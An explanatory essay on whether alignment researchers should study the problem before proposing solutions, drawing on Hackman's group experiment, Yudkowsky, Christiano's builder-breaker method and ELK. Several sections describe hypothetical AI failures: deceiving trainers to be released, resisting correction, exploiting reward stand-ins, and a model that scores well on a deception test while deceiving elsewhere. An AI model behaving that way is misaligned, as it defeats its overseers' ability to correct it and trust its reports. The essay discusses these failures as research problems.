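The experiment by Hackman and colleagues is the best-known kind of case in which discussion first seems not to pay. They divided 144 male students at Yale into 36 groups of four and gave each group 35 minutes to assemble electrical components, each with a price. The goal was to produce as much value as possible. A third of the groups had to spend about five of their minutes planning, a third had instructions to start work immediately, and the rest received no special instruction. In half of the groups, everyone had the same list of orders. In the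 others, the lists differed, so members had to compare them to see the whole picture. Average output was as follows:

| Order lists | Plan first | Start immediately | No special instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different for each member | $37.75 | $34.59 | $32.97 |
| Same for everyone | $32.42 | $38.70 | $31.64 |

So which instruction worked better depended on the lists. The evidence for this reversal is modest, with only six groups in each cell. It is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test but would narrowly miss significance in a two-sided one.

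The main drawback of planning seems to have been the time it took. When everyone had the same list, groups that had planned produced $0.92 a minute once they began, almost the same as the $0.90 for groups that had started immediately. When the lists differed, groups that had planned produced $1.23 a minute, against $0.80 for the others, which more than made up for the five minutes they had spent planning.

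The last column of the table complicates the case against planning. Groups with no special instruction hardly discussed strategy, just like those urged to start immediately. Yet with identical lists they produced $7 less than the groups urged to start, and slightly less than the groups that had planned. So skipping the discussion cannot by itself explain the $38.70. Hackman and colleagues credit the pep talk about hard work that came with the instruction to start, so a group that skips planning without the pep talk may gain nothing.

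All of this concerns planning how to work, not analysing a problem. The students knew what to build and how to build it, and had only to choose what to make and how to divide the labour. Their planning sheet had them agree on a goal and share information, as any group following Maier's edict would, but then had them make a plan. Nothing on it required them to hold back a solution. The experiment is best read as evidence that talking first helps when members know different things, which also makes a hidden profile hard.

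It was hard to get the students to plan. In early trials, Hackman and colleagues only asked groups to discuss their strategy before starting, and most were unable or unwilling to. Often they began assembling components right away, sometimes saying they could discuss strategy as they worked, but they rarely did. The groups in the main experiment planned only after the experimenter had explained why it would help and given them a sheet with three steps to tick off.

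## The advice applied to AI alignment

In 2007, Yudkowsky had in mind the problem of Friendly AI, meaning an AI with a good effect on the world. Researchers now mostly speak of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend. Hackman's students knew what they were building and could calculate its worth after their 35 minutes, but people working on Yudkowsky's problem have neither advantage.

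### Instant answers

Yudkowsky's complaint that most people settle the problem of Friendly AI within fifteen seconds is more a joke than a measurement. When a commenter who worked in AI asked whom he had been talking to, he replied that he meant people outside the field, such as "a random user on an IRC channel" (an online chat room). He added that AI researchers might also settle the problem too quickly, since Friendly AI is harder than AI itself.

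The footnote to the remark refers to *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky's (2006) draft chapter for a book that Oxford University Press published in 2008. He writes that people commonly call Friendly AI impossible because a powerful enough AI could rewrite its own code and remove any constraint. He answers that an AI able to change its goals would not necessarily want to. For example, he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently doesn't want people to die. He thinks people should study the problem in the best technical detail available before they call it impossible.

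Maier's edict forbids suggesting solutions, so it would not have ruled out the answer "it can't be done." But that answer ends the discussion as early as a proposed solution would, so someone who holds the problem-first view should probably treat it as the same mistake.

The chapter also gives a reason for caution that did not apply to Maier's groups, which stood to lose some output if they settled for a mediocre work schedule. Yudkowsky thought people could survive not knowing how to build a Friendly AI, as long as they knew they didn't know. He saw a mistaken belief that an AI would be friendly as the obvious path to catastrophe. On this view, the main benefit of holding off is less false confidence, which the small-group experiments on the edict did not measure.

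In *Fake Utility Functions*, a post from December 2007, Yudkowsky quotes the edict again and criticises one instant answer. He often met people who thought they had found the one simple utility function that would make a superintelligence safe. A utility function scores how good each outcome is, and the AI tries to get the highest score. One proposal is that the AI should maximise complexity. If a critic asks what would happen to a mother's love for her children, the proposer replies that the AI would see how complex the relationship is and encourage it.

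Yudkowsky points out that an AI searching for the most complexity would check whether anything was more complex than families. The proposer also defends complexity by saying that it leads to love, which suggests that love is what he really values. Yudkowsky concludes that people have many values that are not derived from one another, and that leaving out just one could be disastrous.

This is a convincing argument against very simple formulas. But Yudkowsky reached it by imagining what would go wrong if someone carried out a hasty proposal. The proposal was quite informative, though not to the person who made it, who wasn't looking for objections. LessWrong users later turned this exercise into *The Friendly AI Game*, in which players post utility functions and others explain how they would go wrong. The game began at a London meet-up, where someone suggested an AI that cared only about one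 small area. Someone else replied that it would probably turn the rest of the universe into a factory for improving that area.

Yudkowsky also thinks he may have encouraged bad answers by describing the problem misleadingly. He used to call an AI's aim its "supergoal", meaning only the goal from which its other goals follow, but some people went looking for the greatest goal of all.

### How long to hold off

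In 2011 Yudkowsky wrote that he tended to be "a bit gruff around people who merely raise questions". He said that in his own philosophical work he found the answers he needed for a specific reason, moved on, and came back to fix them if a new insight made that necessary. A commenter quoted the 2007 post and asked whether he had changed his mind.

Other commenters tried to reconcile the two. One said that "not immediately" doesn't mean "never", and suggested having a detailed working guess within a year. Another thought that by 2011 Yudkowsky believed he had already done the necessary thinking. If so, his attitude had changed only if he had lowered his original standard for understanding the problem rather than met it, and the commenter did not know what that standard was.

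Uncertainty about when to stop discussing the problem seriously weakens the edict as advice about research. Maier told groups to discuss the problem as thoroughly as possible, but the length of an experimental session limits that discussion. Researchers have no such limit, so they can always say that the problem needs more study, or that they have studied it enough.

Yudkowsky had also conceded something to the propose-and-test view in his 2006 draft. He wrote that in theory you should first say what you want and then work out how to get it, but in practice you often need deep technical understanding to work out what you want.

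### A team that argued about the problem first

The clearest deliberate use of the advice dates from 2022. A team of trainees in SERI MATS, a programme for new alignment researchers, had to choose a project under the researcher John Wentworth. They wanted to work on the hardest part of alignment without becoming anchored to a pet solution. They therefore began by arguing in a shared document about what the hardest part was, and published a tidied version as *The Core of the Alignment Problem is*. It contains ten candidates:

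| Candidate | Why it might be the hardest part |
|---|---|
| Pointing at a goal | Nobody can reliably aim an AI at even a simple target, such as making diamonds |
| Distribution shift | The AI's goals have to hold up in situations unlike its training |
| Corrigibility | The AI has to defer to people and let them switch it off |
| Goodharting | People will train the AI on a stand-in for what they want, and a powerful AI will exploit the difference |
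| Mesa-optimisers | Training may produce an AI with a different goal that happened to score well |
| Ontology identification | The AI may think in concepts that people can't translate into their own |
| Wireheading | The AI may learn to pursue its reward signal and nothing else |
| Deception | The AI may behave well in training so that people will release it |
| Non-agentic AI | People need a capable AI that does not pursue aims in the world |
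| Sharp left turn | The AI's abilities may suddenly extend much further than its good behaviour |

For each candidate, the team listed assumptions that would support it. For instance, they thought pointing at a goal was tractable only if some form of the natural abstraction hypothesis held (roughly, the idea that very different minds will arrive at the same basic concepts). One member argued that if the hypothesis were only weakly true, pointing would be an even bigger problem, while another thought pointing would be a bad way to frame the problem in that case.

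They settled on distribution shift, largely because it connected several other candidates. It explained why mesa-optimisers are dangerous and why translating the AI's concepts matters, and it fitted well with the sharp left turn. But they told readers that the framings mattered more than the choice.

Publishing the list also brought corrections. A commenter doubted that a good account of corrigibility would take the form of a utility function and pointed out that the team was misusing the word "crux". A team member agreed with both points. So people can test a description of a problem by showing it to others, much as they can test a proposed solution.

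The team still discussed solutions, though. Its list of problems includes corrigibility and non-agentic AI, which are also strategies for making AI safe. The team also talked a lot about quantilizers and how to make them more capable. A quantilizer is a proposed kind of AI that picks at random from a range of fairly good actions instead of always taking the best one. This overlap is understandable, because a problem in technical work is often something that existing proposals fail to do. But it suggests that even people who set out to follow the edict will find it hard to follow strictly.

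The post ends when the team chooses a problem. It includes no research results and no comparison with a team that skipped the discussion, so it shows how researchers can apply the advice but not whether doing so improves their work.

### The builder-breaker method

Paul Christiano, who founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), works in nearly the opposite way. In *My research methodology*, he looks for ways of training AI for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends with the AI strategically deceiving people and resisting correction. He writes down a method, then starts to tell such a story about it and fills in the details. If the details contradict each other, he backtracks. If he becomes convinced that the story could happen, he looks for a new method or assumption and starts again.

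ARC's 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows, uses a dialogue between a Builder, who proposes solutions, and a Breaker, who attacks them. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* recommends treating this exchange as a cooperative game, because safety researchers on both sides share a goal.

A short version, adapted from Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* with invented numbers, concerns how to train a truthful AI:

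1. The builder proposes asking the AI 1,000 questions and rewarding it whenever it matches the trainers' answers.
2. The breaker points out that the trainers will be wrong about some of them, say ten. An AI that tells the truth then scores 990, while one that says whatever the trainers believe scores 1,000.
3. The builder corrects the ten mistakes.
4. The breaker replies that both AIs now score 1,000, so the training gives no reason to prefer the truthful one. They will differ only when people are wrong, which is when people most need the truth.

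This takes a few minutes and doesn't require training a model. It also describes the problem better: finding training that separates truthfulness from agreement when people can't answer the question themselves. People might have reached the same description by discussing truthfulness in general, but probably not as quickly.

The method depends heavily on the breaker's imagination, since a bad proposal can survive if nobody thinks of a story in which it fails. The method can also eliminate proposals that would work in practice, because the story only has to be plausible. Christiano accepts this second drawback because he wants proposals that would work however the facts about neural networks turn out.

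### Soares, Christiano and Wentworth

In 2022 Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went through about a dozen plans for alignment and asked whether each would help with the sharp left turn. He thought most would not, and predicted "death by problem not assailed". He wanted many more proposals, but ones that addressed the hard part of the problem. He would have been more hopeful if two hundred people had been pursuing a hundred fairly unrelated plans of that kind, even if he expected any given plan to fail.

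Christiano replied in a comment that researchers should work on the hardest difficulties they can describe concretely, and should not become too pessimistic about an approach until they see fairly concretely where it gets stuck. He wrote that researchers at ARC describe specific ways an AI's abilities could extend far beyond its training, such as following longer chains of logic or learning by trial and error after release. They then ask whether a given alignment method would extend along with those abilities, and add any gap to their list of problems. He found Soares's account of the sharp left turn too vague for this, and suspected that its vagueness hid "fatal holes".

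Wentworth thought Christiano was assuming that describing the problem concretely is not the hard part. If describing it is the hard part, working on the parts people can already describe may help with the rest too slowly to ever solve it. He sees similar obstacles recur across many proposals, and would study what those obstacles have in common and mostly ignore plans that don't address them. Another commenter warned that someone could instead spend forever trying to define a difficulty that does not exist.

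Christiano and Wentworth disagree mainly about how soon researchers can trust a pattern in failed proposals. Christiano said he would probably agree if researchers had examined a range of plausible approaches, found that they failed, and introduced the sharp left turn to describe what the failures had in common. He did not think this had happened, because existing methods fail for more basic reasons. Wentworth's approach also starts from proposals that failed, so neither is following Maier's edict.

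### What a failed proposal can teach

The choice between the problem-first and propose-and-test views of alignment therefore depends largely on whether researchers can learn from failed proposals without serious harm. If low-stakes failures have little in common with the dangerous ones, studying the problem first looks much better.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that alignment research did poorly while it lacked this feedback. Before OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they relied on theory, philosophical argument and a few toy experiments. She thinks this work did very little to show how to align powerful AI and may have spread misleading ideas. A commenter objected that if the problem is as hard as the early theorists believed, they were likely to fail whatever they did. The commenter also doubted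 that making a chatbot behave well is progress on the same problem.

The early record is some evidence against working without capable systems, but little evidence about when to propose solutions. Some of the work that Belrose criticises did propose concrete solutions, such as Stuart Russell's "assistance games", in which a machine is uncertain what a person wants and has to learn it. But the researchers had no capable AI to try these solutions on.

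Feedback is now much easier to get for some parts of the alignment problem. In 2026, the AI company Anthropic studied whether AI agents could do alignment research. It chose failures such as deception partly because many of them already have public benchmarks, and contrasted them with problems that are hard to supervise, including ELK.

But a benchmark can also mislead. If researchers try to stop a model from deceiving people by training it on cases like those in a deception test, its score could improve while it continues to deceive people in other situations.

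This would partly favour the propose-and-test view, since the researchers could try the obvious fix and learn that it falls short. But the test alone would make the fix look like a success. The researchers would need a second measure to see the failure, and choosing a good one requires some thought about what the problem is.

A commenter on *can we safely automate alignment research* suspects that some experimental alignment researchers aren't measuring what they think they are, and may be relying on an assumption they never noticed making. Repeating the experiment would not help, because each repetition would contain the same assumption.

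Some failures may also come too late to learn from. Soares does not expect present models to give much more warning of the sharp left turn than they already have. Yudkowsky's 2006 draft gives an example of such a failure, based on a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Hibbard suggested that machines learn to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language, and that designers build the result into more powerful machines as their values. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI might count a microscopic picture of a smiley face as a smiling human. While the AI was weak, it could produce smiles only by doing what people wanted, so it would seem to work. Once it was powerful enough, it could fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces.

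Discovering this by experiment would have been too dangerous. Yudkowsky found it on paper, as a breaker would, which takes little effort but doesn't show whether a real system would behave that way. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since looked for firmer feedback on a narrower question. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes ARC's goal as estimating how often a model would cause a catastrophe, and training the model until the estimate is acceptably low. For now, ARC's researchers develop methods for estimating what simple neural networks will do, and compare them with running the networks on random inputs. Their methods often do far better. A method that does worse fails clearly and without serious consequences, though success on simple networks may not carry over to estimating catastrophes in large ones.

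### Guiding research and dismissing it

Several guides for new alignment researchers from 2022 and 2023 link to Yudkowsky's 2007 post, and the idea of defining the hard part first is still current. A recent LessWrong post argues that most technical safety work makes no progress on the hard part, and tries to define it. The post first defines alignment as building a person's preferences into a smarter machine, then points out that a detailed simulation of the person's brain, with extra time to think, would meet this definition. Since the necessary brain scanning seems to be at least decades away, the post changes the definition to require a machine that quickly *learns* a person's preferences without damaging them.

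On this account, the hard part is that the relationship between the machine and the person is too complicated to write down in advance. The machine has to learn it, but a machine capable of learning it can also interfere with its own training. This work starts with the problem, yet the author improved the definition by finding a solution that satisfied it but didn't help. The author also accepts that a difficulty counts as the hard part only if it affects all the known approaches, so it has to be checked against other people's proposals.

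These researchers use the idea to choose what to work on. Using it to reject someone else's proposal unexamined is much harder to justify. Maier's edict is a rule about when to suggest solutions, and it provides no way to judge one already suggested. A critic also rarely knows how long the proposer thought before proposing it. Even a fifteen-second answer could be right, and if it is wrong, people learn from it only if someone explains where it fails.

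Wentworth's policy of mostly ignoring plans that don't address the main obstacles comes fairly close to this kind of dismissal. Researchers can't examine everything, so they need a filter like this, but it works only if they understand the plans they ignore. Soares warned that he was probably misrepresenting some people's plans, and some of them said that he had. A member of the ELK project replied that the project did not rely on asking an AI whether it was being deceptive, since the AI might not know, and was not meant to solve the sharp left turn.

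Hibbard objected to Yudkowsky's account of his proposal too. In *Reply to AIRisk*, he argued that Yudkowsky confused reinforcement learning, a general framework for learning from rewards, with one particular kind of neural network. Hibbard had also replaced the 2001 proposal with a newer one in 2004. But Yudkowsky had described in detail how he thought the AI would fail, so Hibbard could identify the step he disagreed with.
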